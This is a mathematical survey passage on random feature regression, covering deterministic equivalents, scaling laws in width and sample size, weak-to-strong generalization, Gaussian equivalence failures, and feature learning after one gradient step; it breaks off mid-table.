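### One equation for finite width and finite data

In terms of the eigenfunctions, a neuron's output is

φ(w·x) = Σ √μⱼ χⱼ(w)ψⱼ(x),

where the functions χⱼ(w) are uncorrelated over random weights and have mean square 1. The network is therefore a linear regression in which both the samples and the neurons are random draws, and we can apply the equivalent for sample covariance matrices twice. The finite number of samples raises the ridge from γ to γ/(1 − N₁/n). The finite number of neurons then converts this into a ridge ν on the eigenvalues μⱼ, which solves

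γ = ν(d − N₁)(1 − N₁/n), with N₁ = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + ν).

N₁ counts the directions that the network fits, and it cannot exceed n or d. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) uses two equations for two effective ridges, and eliminating one ridge gives the equation above. Mei and Montanari's equation for unstructured inputs is the case in which p eigenvalues equal a₁²/p and infinitely many tiny ones sum to r.

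Let bⱼ be the target's coefficient on ψⱼ, σ² the variance of the label noise, and N₂ the sum N₁ with each term squared. Define

Υ = [N₂ + (N₁ − N₂)²/(d − N₂)]/n.

The bias and variance of Defilippis and colleagues then become

bias = [Σ bⱼ²ν²/(μⱼ + ν)² + ((N₁ − N₂)/(d − N₂)) Σ bⱼ²νμⱼ/(μⱼ + ν)²]/(1 − Υ),

variance = σ²Υ/(1 − Υ).

The first sum in the bias is the part of the target that the ridge suppresses. The second is the error from having only d random neurons, which disappears as d grows. If the data are unlimited and the ridge vanishes, then N₁ = d and Υ = 0, and the two sums combine into Σ bⱼ²ν/(μⱼ + ν), the error of the best combination of d random neurons.

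### A bound relative to the error itself

These formulas do not contain the input dimension p. Defilippis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test error differs from the predicted value by at most a small fraction of that value. For typical spectra and a ridge that is not too small, this fraction is of order 1/√n + 1/√d, up to logarithms. The result applies to each fixed target and allows infinitely many eigenvalues.

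Theorems for the proportional regime usually state that the difference between the error and its prediction goes to 0. If the error itself goes to 0, a prediction of exactly 0 also satisfies this, so such a theorem reveals little about how the error falls. For example, if the error falls as n^(−3/4), an absolute bound of order n^(−1/2) on the difference is larger than the error and cannot confirm the exponent, but a relative bound of the same order can.

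The proof assumes that quadratic forms in the vectors with entries √μⱼψⱼ(x) and √μⱼχⱼ(w) concentrate around their means with exponential tails. Independent entries with light tails satisfy this assumption, but Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features do not. The proof also requires technical conditions on the spectrum and the target, which power laws meet. Simulations suggest that the formula holds more widely than the proof covers. With erf features and 300 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the predicted and measured errors agreed closely.

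### How the error falls with n and d

Suppose μⱼ = j^(−α) and bⱼ² = j^(−1−2ατ). The exponent τ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. At τ = ½, the target is on the border of the class of functions with finite kernel norm.

Write J = ν^(−1/α) for the number of eigenvalues above ν. Both N₁ and N₂ are then of order J, and splitting the sums in the bias at j = J gives a test error of order

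J^(−2α min(τ, 1)) + J^(1−2α min(τ, ½))/d + σ²J/n.

The three terms come from the directions that are not fitted, from the random neurons, and from the label noise. The ridge controls J, which is of order (d/γ)^(1/α) until it reaches the smaller of n and d.

In an infinitely wide network, the middle term is 0. The other two balance at J = n^(1/(1+2α min(τ, 1))), where the error is of order

n^(−2α min(τ, 1)/(1+2α min(τ, 1))).

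For τ ≤ 1, no method can achieve a better exponent over all targets of this smoothness. For τ > 1, the exponent stops improving because ridge regression cannot use the extra smoothness.

A finite network keeps this rate if the middle term does not exceed the last one, which requires d to be at least of order

n^(1 − 2α min(τ, ½)/(1+2α min(τ, 1))).

Defilippis and colleagues prove that this width is the smallest possible for the formula. For τ < ½, the width equals J, so a network of exactly this width needs no particular ridge, because the width itself limits the number of fitted directions. For τ between ½ and 1, it is smaller than the width Rudi and Rosasco showed to be sufficient in 2017.

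At the best ridge, the relative bound implies that these rates hold for the actual test error, not just the formula's prediction. For much smaller ridges, Defilippis and colleagues prove the rates only for the formula.

### An example with α = 2

ReLU has α = 2 for unit inputs in four dimensions. If τ = ¾, then bⱼ² = j^(−4), the best error is of order n^(−3/4), and J is of order n^(1/4). In this case √n neurons are enough, while Rudi and Rosasco's result requires n^(5/8). Ignoring constants, this means 10,000 neurons rather than 100,000 for 100 million samples.

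For these exponents, all the sums have closed forms. The table gives the formula's test error, multiplied by 100,000, for μⱼ = j^(−2), σ² = 1 and the best ridge in each case.

| n | d = 100 | d = √n | Infinitely wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 239 | 239 | 131 |
| 160,000 | 74 | 29.1 | 16.8 |
| 2,560,000 | 43 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Each row has 16 times as many samples as the one above, so the law predicts an eighth of the error. The last two columns follow it closely. With √n neurons, the error falls at about the same rate as that of the infinitely wide network but remains about 1.7 times as large. With 100 neurons, the error levels off at about 40.

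### What a smoother activation changes

On the sphere, every activation gives the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, so changing φ changes α but not the target's coefficients. The next table uses the example's target and compares the activations max(t, 0)^m in four dimensions, assuming that biases supply any missing degrees. The case m = 0 is a step from 0 to 1. The last column is the error from label noise in an infinitely wide network with no ridge.

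| Activation | α | Error with the best ridge | Smallest width | Noise error, no ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4/3 | n^(−0.73) | n^0.64 | 0.33σ² |
| ReLU | 2 | n^(−0.75) | n^0.50 | σ² |
| ReLU squared | 8/3 | n^(−0.75) | n^0.33 | 1.67σ² |
| ReLU cubed | 10/3 | n^(−0.75) | n^0.25 | 2.33σ² |

When the ridge penalty is tuned, the activation hardly affects how fast the error falls, unless its kernel is too rough for the target, as with the step function. The activation has a larger effect on the width required, because a smooth activation puts more of its variance into the leading directions, so the network needs fewer neurons to cover them.

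Without a ridge, the order reverses. An infinitely wide network fits all the labels, so N₁ = n. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, N₂ = (1 − 1/α)N₁, and the variance settles at (α − 1)σ² regardless of the number of samples. The tail of small eigenvalues acts as a built-in ridge, as the residual r does for unstructured inputs, and slower decay makes this ridge stronger. For a smooth activation whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, the variance grows without bound. These figures come from the equivalent, although the concentration assumption does not cover harmonics in four dimensions.

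### A scaling law for the training error

If d is less than n, the training error stays above 0 even without a ridge. Liao and Mahoney derive how this error scales for labels y = K^(1/2)g, where K is the kernel matrix of the training samples and g is a standard Gaussian vector. These labels contain no noise, and their component along each eigenvector of K has variance equal to the corresponding eigenvalue.

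The ridgeless training error was (κ₀/n)yᵀ(K + κ₀I)⁻¹y, where κ₀ is the value at which the fit uses d degrees of freedom. Averaging over g gives κ₀d/n. Suppose the j-th eigenvalue of K is Cj^(−α) with α > 1, and d/n stays fixed. Then κ₀ has the same order as the smallest eigenvalues of K, and the training error is of order n^(−α).

Liao and Mahoney contrast this with a rate of 1/n for linear regression, where the mean squared difference between the fitted values and the noiseless labels on the training inputs is σ²p/n, with σ²p fixed. This comparison overstates the nonlinear network's advantage, because its eigenvalues have a bounded sum. The mean square of its labels therefore also shrinks as 1/n, and the error relative to that mean square falls only as n^(−(α−1)). With α = 2 and d = n/2, the training error is about 2.7C/n² and the labels have mean square 1.6C/n, so the relative error is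 about 1.7/n. The law also holds only for noiseless labels, because noise of variance σ² would add σ²(1 − d/n) to the error, and this term does not shrink.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 that a pretrained GPT-4 model, fine-tuned on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, could outperform its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a student's error can also fall faster than its teacher's. Their teacher is a random features model fitted to n noisy true labels, and their student is another random features model fitted to the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs.

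The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's only if the student fits fewer directions, by a factor that is a power of n. The teacher's noise spreads over all the directions the teacher fits, and the student keeps only the noise in the directions it fits itself. If noise dominates the teacher's error and the teacher is not already optimal, a suitable ridge and width always give the student a faster rate. In the example above, with a very wide teacher and almost no ridge, the teacher's error does not fall as n grows, but the error of a student with about n fresh inputs and a well-chosen ridge falls as n^(−3/4).

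A student can also correct errors caused by the teacher's limited width, even when the true labels have no noise, but only if τ > ½ and the student is wider than the teacher. In the same example, a teacher with n^0.4 neurons has an error of order n^(−0.70) at its best ridge. By Wu and colleagues' formulas, a student with √n neurons and only n^0.3 fresh inputs reaches n^(−0.75). No student improves on the exponent of a teacher whose width and ridge are both optimal.

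Wu and colleagues prove these exponents for the deterministic equivalent of the student's error. Their bound on the gap between the equivalent and the actual error is absolute, not relative, so it confirms only slow rates, not ones as fast as n^(−3/4). They conjecture that a relative bound holds. In simulations of a Gaussian linear model with 20,000 dimensions, theory and experiment agreed closely.

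### Quadratic improvement

Early stopping, like ridge regression, can keep a student from learning its teacher's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* by Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studies an infinitely wide student trained this way by gradient flow. The teacher has unlimited true labels, so only its width d limits its accuracy. As before, gradient flow learns directions with large eigenvalues first, while much of the teacher's error lies in directions with smaller ones.

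"Quadratic" improvement means that the student's error is of the order of the teacher's error squared, for example 0.0001 instead of 0.01. No larger improvement is possible within the equivalent. If the target has mean square 1, the teacher's error is the average of ν/(μⱼ + ν) with weights bⱼ². The student's error is at least the average of the squares of these numbers, which is never less than the square of their average. This limit holds for any activation and any stopping time.

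Oliveira and Paquette show that a ReLU network attains the bound when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and the target is a single harmonic of degree k that ReLU can represent. When d is much larger than p^k, the teacher's error is of order p^k/d. For k = 2 and d = p³, the teacher's error is of order 1/p, and the student's is of order 1/p² if training stops at the right time. If training continues too long, the student fits the teacher's errors too and loses its advantage.

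Other non-polynomial activations give the same result as long as their degree-k Hermite coefficient is not 0. Tanh has a₂ = 0, so it fails for k = 2, as it did on the XOR mixture.

The theorems are about the equivalents. Oliveira and Paquette derived these by treating the network's features as Gaussian, and they assume without proof that the ratio of the actual errors to the equivalents goes to 1 for the ReLU network. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions support the assumption.

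Early stopping can help less when the target mixes several degrees, because each degree needs its own stopping time. If the teacher is wide enough to learn every degree in the target, stopping in a suitable window still improves the error by a power of p, but the improvement need not be quadratic. In one example with d = p⁵, a target of degree 2 with a small part of degree 4 gives a teacher error of order p^(−3) and a best student error of order p^(−5), whereas a quadratic improvement would give p^(−6). In another example with d = p³, the degree-4 part is beyond the teacher's capacity and makes up a share of order 1/p of the target. The teacher and student errors are then both of order 1/p, so early stopping reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

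## Samples growing as the square of the dimension

On a high-dimensional sphere, a teacher network can learn a harmonic of degree k once its width is much larger than p^k. The number of samples needed scales similarly. In the proportional regime, n is of order p, so a network learns at most the linear part of its target, and the quadratic coefficient a₂ of the activation acts mainly as part of the residual r. When n and d grow like p², the network also begins to learn the quadratic part, and a₂ affects the errors separately from r.

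### The quadratic part of the kernel matrix

Take inputs on the unit sphere and standard Gaussian weights, so that K_ij is again the sum of a_k²(x_i·x_j)^k. For two different samples, (x_i·x_j)² has mean 1/p. Subtract this mean and rescale so that the diagonal entries equal 1:

G₂ has the entries [(x_i·x_j)² − 1/p]/(1 − 1/p).

This matrix is a Gram matrix, because (x_i·x_j)² is the inner product of two vectors that list all products of two coordinates. There are p(p+1)/2 different products. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so subtracting the mean removes one dimension and leaves M₂ = p(p+1)/2 − 1. G₂ is therefore a Gram matrix of n samples in M₂ dimensions, just as XᵀX is one in p dimensions.

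*Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that the eigenvalues of G₂ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio n/M₂, even though all M₂ products are functions of the same p numbers. When n = p = 1,000, the ratio is 0.002 and the law puts all eigenvalues between 0.91 and 1.09, so G₂ is close to the identity. This is why the linear approximation works in the proportional regime. When n = p²/2, the ratio is about 1 and the eigenvalues spread from 0 to 4.

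The cubic and higher terms still contribute only a multiple of the identity, because there are far more than p² cubic products. Write r₂ = r − a₂² for what remains of the residual. Up to small changes in the first two coefficients,

K ≈ a₀²11ᵀ + a₁²XᵀX + a₂²G₂ + r₂I.

XᵀX now has only p nonzero eigenvalues, each close to n/p, which grows without limit. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty fits the corresponding directions completely, so it now fully learns the linear part of the target, which was hard to learn when n was of order p.

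For ReLU, r₂ is only 0.011, because the quadratic part made up most of the residual. With n = p²/2, the bulk of the spectrum runs from 0.011 to 0.33. For tanh and the sign function, a₂ is 0, so the additional samples do not help with a quadratic target.

The same pattern repeats at every degree. Let n be of order p^k, and let M_k be the number of independent directions of degree k, which is close to p^k/k!. The degrees below k give a few very large eigenvalues, degree k gives a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with ratio n/M_k, and the degrees above k give a ridge r_k, the part of E[φ(ξ)²] that remains after subtracting a₀² to a_k². Kernel regression with ridge λ then fits everything below degree k. It treats the parts of the target above degree k as label noise, and on degree k it behaves like linear ridge regression with a penalty of

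(r_k + λ)/a_k²

added to G_k. Misiakiewicz proves the resulting error formula for inputs on the sphere and for inputs with entries ±1. In the proof, the target's coefficients from degree k upwards are random, so the formula holds for typical targets. A proof for every fixed target would need finer control of the eigenvectors of G_k.

### Which degree a network of finite width learns

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, also vary the width. They let the number of samples n and the width d grow as any two powers of the dimension p. If neither power is a whole number, the network learns the best polynomial approximation of the target whose degree is the smaller power rounded down. With n = p^2.5 and d = p^1.5, it learns only the linear part because it has too few neurons. Raising the width to p^2.1 adds the quadratic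 part. Raising it further to p^4 brings no improvement in the limit because there are too few samples.

As a rule of thumb, the error is the larger of the error of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data and the error of the same network trained on unlimited data. The rule fails when n and d are of the same order.

If n and d are both of order p^k, the limiting error has the same form as Mei and Montanari's formula for the proportional regime, with p replaced by p^k/k!, a₁ by a_k and r by r_k. The mean square of the target's degree-k part replaces ‖β∗‖², and everything above degree k counts as noise. (At one point the paper divides by k! where its own definition multiplies.) The activation again enters through only two numbers, but which two depends on the amount of data.

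The earlier result on the best ridge carries over. For an infinitely wide network, the best ridge is λ = a_k²/SNR − r_k, or 0 if that is negative, where SNR now compares the degree-k part of the target with the noise and all higher parts. For ReLU, the critical ratio a_k²/r_k rises from 2.75 at degree 1 to 1/(π − 3), or about 7.1, at degree 2. ReLU's implicit regularisation is therefore weaker at degree 2, and an explicit ridge helps over a wider range of noise levels. The absolute value has the same ratio at degree 2, since it equals 2ReLU(t) − t.

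The theorem requires a₀ to a_k to be nonzero and r_k to be positive. ReLU meets these conditions for k = 1 and 2 but not for k = 3, because its cubic coefficient is 0. A ReLU whose kink lies away from 0 meets them at every degree. The theorem also assumes that the target's coefficients are random from degree k upwards, as for kernel regression, but Hu and colleagues conjecture that any fixed target gives the same limit. Their simulations support this. The theory agreed with averages over 100 runs for p = 50, a cubic activation and a target that was a cubic polynomial of a single projection.

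Hu and colleagues also show how to estimate the test error without test data. Whether n and d grow at the same rate or at different rates, the error on new noisy labels is asymptotically the training error divided by (γ tr Q/n)². Statisticians call this estimate generalised cross-validation.

### Several peaks as the data grow

The error can peak at n = d, as in the proportional regime, and near n = p^k/k! for each degree k.

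The peak at n = d occurs at any common rate of growth. Suppose n and d both grow like p^1.5. The network learns the linear part of the target completely and nothing above it. If F² is the mean square of the part it cannot learn, the formulas simplify without a ridge to a test error of

F² + (F² + σ²) · min(n, d)/|n − d|.

For noiseless labels and d = 2n this is 2F², twice the error the network would have if the unlearned part did not affect its fit. The earlier example with K = I gave the same values.

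The other peaks have the same cause as the one near n = p in the proportional regime, and the ridge r_k keeps them finite. They occur when the width is at least of order n and n passes the number of directions of some degree. The next table gives the error of an infinitely wide ReLU network with no ridge penalty as the number of samples increases. The linear and quadratic parts of the target each have mean square 1, so predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 2. The label noise also has mean square 1.

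| Samples | Linear part missed | Quadratic part missed | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p/2 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.54 | 2.11 |
| p | 0.29 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.17 |
| 4p | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| between p and p² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| p²/4 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| p²/2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| p² | 0 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2p² | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As the sample size grows, the error rises, falls to a plateau, rises slightly and falls again. At the first step, the quadratic part of the target adds to the label noise and so contributes to the variance. At the second step, only the label noise is left, but the weaker built-in ridge lets the variance reach about the same height. Tuning the ridge at each sample size removes both peaks.

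These limits treat p and p² as infinitely far apart, which is far from true in a simulation. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2022) tested the theory where it should be less accurate, using kernel regression in only 24 dimensions with up to 24,000 samples. In 24 dimensions there are 24 linear directions, 299 quadratic, 2,576 cubic and 17,250 quartic ones, so four peaks are possible in that range of sample sizes. The measured curve had several descents and stayed surprisingly close to the prediction. With a small spectral gap, where the higher degrees carry relatively more weight, the peaks disappeared.

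### Two targets that a Gaussian model cannot tell apart

A form of Gaussian equivalence also holds for ridge regression at these larger sample sizes. Hu and colleagues replace each harmonic of the input and each harmonic of the weights with an independent Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance, and the limiting errors stay the same. Equivalence extends to other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, in the proportional regime but not when n is of order p².

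In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with two targets on standard Gaussian inputs. Write h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2 and h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6 for the normalised Hermite polynomials. The first target depends on one direction, a unit vector u:

y = 1 + 2h₂(u·x) + h₃(u·x).

The second target also has a constant part of 1, a quadratic part of size 2 and a cubic part of size 1, but random coefficients spread the quadratic and cubic parts over all the products of coordinates. A Gaussian surrogate, which keeps only the means and covariances of labels and features, predicts the same errors for both targets.

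They fitted a ReLU network with p = 50, n = 0.5p² = 1,250 and a ridge penalty of 0.001. They trained it with the squared loss or the hinge loss and tested it with the squared loss or the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong decisions.

| Training loss | Test loss | Target spread over many directions | Target along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | surrogate correct | surrogate correct |
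| Squared | 0–1 | surrogate correct | surrogate wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | surrogate correct | surrogate wrong |
| Hinge | 0–1 | surrogate correct | surrogate wrong |

### The chi-squared term

A simpler model shows where the surrogate goes wrong. Let the features be all the quadratic products themselves, which amounts to an infinitely wide network with a purely quadratic activation. Every prediction then has the form

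f(x) = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

for some symmetric p-by-p matrix B. If B has eigenvalues b₁, …, b_p and unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_p, this equals the sum of b_i h₂(u_i·x). The projections u_i·x are independent standard Gaussians, so f is a weighted sum of independent, centred chi-squared variables. Its variance is the sum of the b_i².

Whether such a sum is nearly Gaussian depends on whether one term dominates. If the variance is 1, the fourth moment of f is

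3 + 12 Σ b_i⁴,

compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If B is random, its eigenvalues are all of order 1/√p, and the excess is about 24/p. For p = 50 the fourth moment is about 3.5. If B = uuᵀ, there is a single eigenvalue of 1 and the fourth moment is 15, however large p becomes.

Now fit such a model by ridge regression to the noiseless target h₂(u·x), whose matrix is uuᵀ. The fitted matrix is αuuᵀ plus an error matrix. The error spreads over so many directions that its largest eigenvalue goes to 0, although its total size τ does not. On a new input the prediction therefore behaves like

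α h₂(g) + τz,

where g = u·x and z is an independent standard Gaussian. In the surrogate, a Gaussian variable replaces h₂(g) in both the label and the prediction. The variances and the covariance are the same as before, so the squared test error is (1 − α)² + τ² either way.

Other test losses depend on the whole distribution. Suppose α = τ and we score only the sign of the prediction. In the surrogate, the label and the prediction are Gaussians with correlation 0.71, and their signs differ 25% of the time. With the true distribution, they differ 28.7% of the time. The true label h₂(g) is never below −0.71 and is positive only when |g| exceeds 1, which happens 32% of the time, while the surrogate's label is positive half the time.

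A non-squared training loss causes a further error, because the fit itself changes. For the squared loss, the relevant limits of the resolvent agree in the two models. The hinge loss gives weight to a sample only if its prediction is on the wrong side of a margin. The number of such samples depends on the distribution of the predictions, not just their variance.

In the proportional regime the problem does not arise for random features with Gaussian inputs, because the network cannot align its quadratic part with u. The term α h₂(g) then disappears, and the rest is jointly Gaussian with g. The quadratic alignment that makes the surrogate fail also made the XOR classes visible when n was of order p².

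Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, find a similar split in linear models on non-Gaussian inputs, where n and p are of the same order. The prediction on a new input x is approximately μ·x plus an independent Gaussian, where μ is the average of the fitted weights over training sets, so the prediction is Gaussian only if μ·x is. In one simulation, they gave each input coordinate a distribution with two peaks and fitted 50 samples in 30 dimensions. With the squared loss, the surrogate predicted the right error even though the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian. When they mixed in some absolute loss, it predicted the wrong error. Part of the theory rests on the conjecture that a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices extends to non-Gaussian data.

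### Keeping one direction exact

The surrogate still fails if we choose more carefully what to replace. If we keep g = u·x as the variable that determines the label and replace the quadratic features by Gaussians independent of g, the labels have the right distribution. But the surrogate network cannot learn the quadratic part of the target, since its features carry no information about g². If we instead replace h₂(g) itself by a Gaussian, the network can learn the quadratic part, but the labels have the wrong distribution.

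The conditional Gaussian equivalent of Wen and colleagues avoids this choice by leaving g alone. For a target that depends on one direction, the output of neuron j becomes

φ(w_j·x) ≈ a₀ + a₁(w_j·u)g + a₂(w_j·u)²h₂(g) + z_j.

The variables z_j are jointly Gaussian and independent of g. Their covariance comes from the linear and quadratic parts of φ in all the other directions, and from independent noise of variance r₂. The only difference from an ordinary Gaussian model is the term in h₂(g). If the labels depend on s directions, the model has s(s + 1)/2 such terms. The model is still easy to analyse because the rest is Gaussian given g, and the limiting errors follow from an optimisation problem in a few variables.

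The products of g with other coordinates also depend on g, but the model does not include this dependence. Only about p of the p²/2 products are of this kind, and the proof shows that the dependence has no effect in the limit.

The correction is proportional to a₂, so it disappears for tanh. It also disappears if the labels don't depend on individual directions, as in the second target. Wen and colleagues then need the quadratic and higher parts of the target to be nearly Gaussian. For a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree, the fourth moment theorem reduces this to checking that the fourth moment, after scaling to variance 1, tends to 3. For quadratic targets, this is the condition on the eigenvalues b_i derived above.

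In a simulation with φ(t) = t², p = 50, n = p² and d = p²/2, the histogram of predictions for a single-direction target was clearly non-Gaussian, and the conditional model reproduced it. For the spread-out target, the histogram was approximately Gaussian.

### What is proved, and for which networks

Wen and colleagues prove that the training errors of the network and the conditional model have the same limit when n and d are of order p². Under further conditions, the test errors agree too. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and the weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere.

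The conditions on the activation are restrictive. It must be a polynomial of fixed degree, although Hermite coefficients that decay fast enough would also suffice. The coefficients a₀ and a₂ may not shrink faster than a power of 1/log p, while a₁ must shrink slowly, like p^(−c) for some c below ½. This last condition is a technical one that limits how fast the p large eigenvalues from the linear part grow. They still grow, so the network can learn the linear part of the target. ReLU satisfies neither the first condition nor the last.

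The training loss must be convex with three bounded derivatives, which holds for the logistic loss but not the hinge loss. The squared loss requires small changes to the proof. The ridge may go to 0, but only slowly, so the theorems do not cover exact interpolation. For the test error, the test loss must be smooth, which rules out the 0–1 loss, and the training loss must have some curvature everywhere in the relevant range, which a slightly modified logistic loss does. The test error result also assumes, like Hu and Lu's theorem for the proportional regime, that a certain derivative has a limit in the simpler model. The theorems therefore do not cover the ReLU experiment with hinge and 0–1 losses, and its agreement with the conditional model is numerical evidence.

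Like Hu and Lu's proof, this one exchanges samples one at a time, but it does so in two rounds. The first round replaces the cubic and higher parts of the features with Gaussian noise, which works if no single output weight dominates. The second replaces the quadratic part in all directions other than u. This requires that the matrix Σ β̂_j w_j w_jᵀ, the finite-network counterpart of B, have no large eigenvalue away from u. Two rounds are used because this is hard to prove for the fitted weights while the higher parts are still present.

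### Classifiers with curved boundaries

With n of order p², a random features classifier can learn quadratic boundaries, and the conditional model describes them. Wen and colleagues give an example with p = 30 and n = 2,250 in which the label is the sign of h₂(u·x). The true boundary is the pair of parallel hyperplanes u·x = ±1. The model gives the probability that the trained network assigns a point to each class, given the point's position along u.

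They also applied the model to logistic regression with almost no ridge penalty. For p = 40 and n = 1,200, the training loss fell steadily as the network widened, while the test loss showed double descent.

The width at which a network can classify all its training samples correctly also depends on the labels. With p = 50 and n = 1,125, Wen and colleagues generated noisy labels from a cubic polynomial of one projection and varied the noise and the width, running 60 trials at each setting. The transition from failure to success lay close to the conditional model's predicted curve, while the Gaussian surrogate predicted its location incorrectly. For purely random labels, the transition is at d = n/2, half the width that regression needs for an exact fit, because a classifier has to match only the sign of each label.

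## A first layer trained by one gradient step

The results so far assume that the first-layer weights W stay at their random starting values. Training makes W depend on the data, so a removed sample or neuron is no longer independent of what remains. The first gradient step is still simple enough to analyse because it changes W by almost exactly a rank-one matrix.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues studied this step in the proportional regime in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022). Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the first-layer weights start with variance 1/p, so w·x is roughly a standard Gaussian. The output weights start at vⱼ/√d, where the vⱼ are independent Gaussians of variance 1/d. One gradient step on the squared loss changes W while the output weights stay fixed. Ridge regression then replaces the output weights, using n fresh samples because the proofs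 need data independent of the trained W.

### The first gradient

With step size η, the step adds to the weight vector of neuron j the vector

ηvⱼ · (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ))φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

The starting prediction ŷ(xᵢ) is only of order 1/√d, so we can drop it. The slope φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) has mean E[φ′(ξ)], which integration by parts turns into E[ξφ(ξ)] = a₁. If we replace the slope by its mean, the step becomes

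wⱼ → wⱼ + ηa₁vⱼq, with q = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Every neuron moves along the same vector q, by an amount proportional to its output weight. This shared movement is a rank-one term in the gradient, and it is absent for activations with a₁ = 0, such as the absolute value. The deviations of the slope from a₁ have no common direction across neurons and samples. Ba and colleagues prove that their contribution to the gradient is smaller in operator norm than the whole gradient by a factor of about 1/√n, up to logarithms.

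Suppose the labels are y = f(u·x) + ε for a unit vector u, and let b₁, b₂, … be the Hermite coefficients of f. The mean of q is b₁u, so q points towards u if the target has a linear part. With finitely many samples, q also contains noise of squared length (p/n)E[y²]. The squared cosine of the angle between q and u is therefore

A = b₁²/(b₁² + (p/n)E[y²]).

For a noiseless tanh target, A is 0.48 when n = p and 0.79 when n = 4p. For an even target, b₁ is 0 and q is pure noise. The same is true of the XOR mixture, so a single gradient step from random weights would not supply the informative direction that the pretrained weights contained for that mixture.

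The trained matrix is a random matrix plus a term of rank one, and its largest singular value leaves the bulk only if that term is strong enough. Its strength is θ = η|a₁|‖q‖, and the threshold is θ > (d/p)^(1/4). (The printed theorem uses the mean square of the noiseless target in ‖q‖, but label noise lengthens q too.) Above the threshold, the squared cosine between the spike's singular vector and u is

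A · [1 − (d/p + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1))].

For a tanh network and a tanh target, with n = 4p and d = 2p, the spike appears at η ≈ 2.9. The squared cosine is 0.57 at η = 5 and approaches 0.79 as η grows. A spike can also appear when b₁ = 0, because noise alone gives q a positive length.

### Small steps leave the network linear

The step shifts the input of neuron j by ηa₁vⱼ(q·x), which is of order η/√d. If η stays bounded as the network grows, each neuron's shift vanishes, but together the shifts form a visible spike. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that the trained network still has the linear equivalent, with the trained weights in place of the random ones. This holds after any fixed number of such steps, provided the ridge regression uses fresh data.

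The trained network therefore cannot beat the best linear predictor, whose error is the mean square of the nonlinear part of f. One small step still lowers the limiting test error at every ratio of n, p and d, unless a₁ or b₁ is 0. In the linear equivalent, the features respond more strongly along q after the step, so ridge regression shrinks the fit less in a direction that matters for the labels.

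When data are abundant, a larger η gives a larger improvement, but the improvement vanishes when the width is very large. Ba and colleagues point out that a wide random network already has a lower error. Another possible reason is that WᵀW is close to (d/p)I when d is much larger than p, so a spike of fixed strength is negligible by comparison.

In simulations with p = 512, the predicted errors matched averages over 50 runs. In one simulation, a ReLU network took 50 gradient steps of size 0.2, and the linear equivalent tracked its test error through the early steps. For that simulation's predictions, Ba and colleagues computed some of the formula's inputs from the simulated weight matrices. They also found that the equivalence can fail if the first layer trains for longer.

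### Large steps can beat every linear predictor

If η grows like √d, the change in W has the same size as W, measured by the sum of squared entries. Neuron j now computes φ(wⱼ·x + sⱼt), where t is the position of x along q and the shift sⱼt has the same order as wⱼ·x. Averaging over neurons with the same s replaces wⱼ·x with a Gaussian variable ξ and gives E[φ(ξ + st)], which is nonlinear in t. The output weights can use this function to fit a nonlinear target.

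For erf, the average is erf(st/√3), so neurons with s = √3 reproduce an erf target exactly. The initial output weights are Gaussian, so some neurons receive a shift close to √3 regardless of the constant in η/√d.

Let τ be the smallest mean squared distance between the target f and such an average. Ba and colleagues prove that for bounded activations, a suitable ridge and n/p large enough, the test error is at most

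10τ + C(√(τp/n) + p/n)

for some constant C. For an erf network and an erf target, τ is 0 and the error falls like p/n. The best linear predictor stays at 0.040 however much data it has. For tanh and tanh, the bound also drops below the linear limit, which is 0.027. These are small margins in absolute terms, since a straight line already explains over 90% of the variance of either target. The result is an upper bound and applies only to pairs of activation and target with a small enough τ.

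### One more degree at a time

In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) filled the gap between bounded steps and steps of order √d by letting the step size η grow like n^α, with α between 0 and ½. They examined the hidden-layer outputs on the fresh samples.

Expanding φ around wⱼ·x turns the shift into a series. The average of the k-th derivative of φ over a Gaussian is √(k!)·a_k, so the k-th term adds to the output of neuron j on sample i

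(a_k/√(k!)) (ηa₁vⱼ)^k (q·xᵢ)^k.

This term is a rank-one matrix with norm of order √n·η^k·d^((1−k)/2), while the untrained features have norm of order √n. It therefore stands out as a spike once η exceeds the order of d^((k−1)/(2k)). Each new spike adds the next power of q·x to the features.

| Exponent α | η for n = 1,000 | Spikes | Highest degree available |
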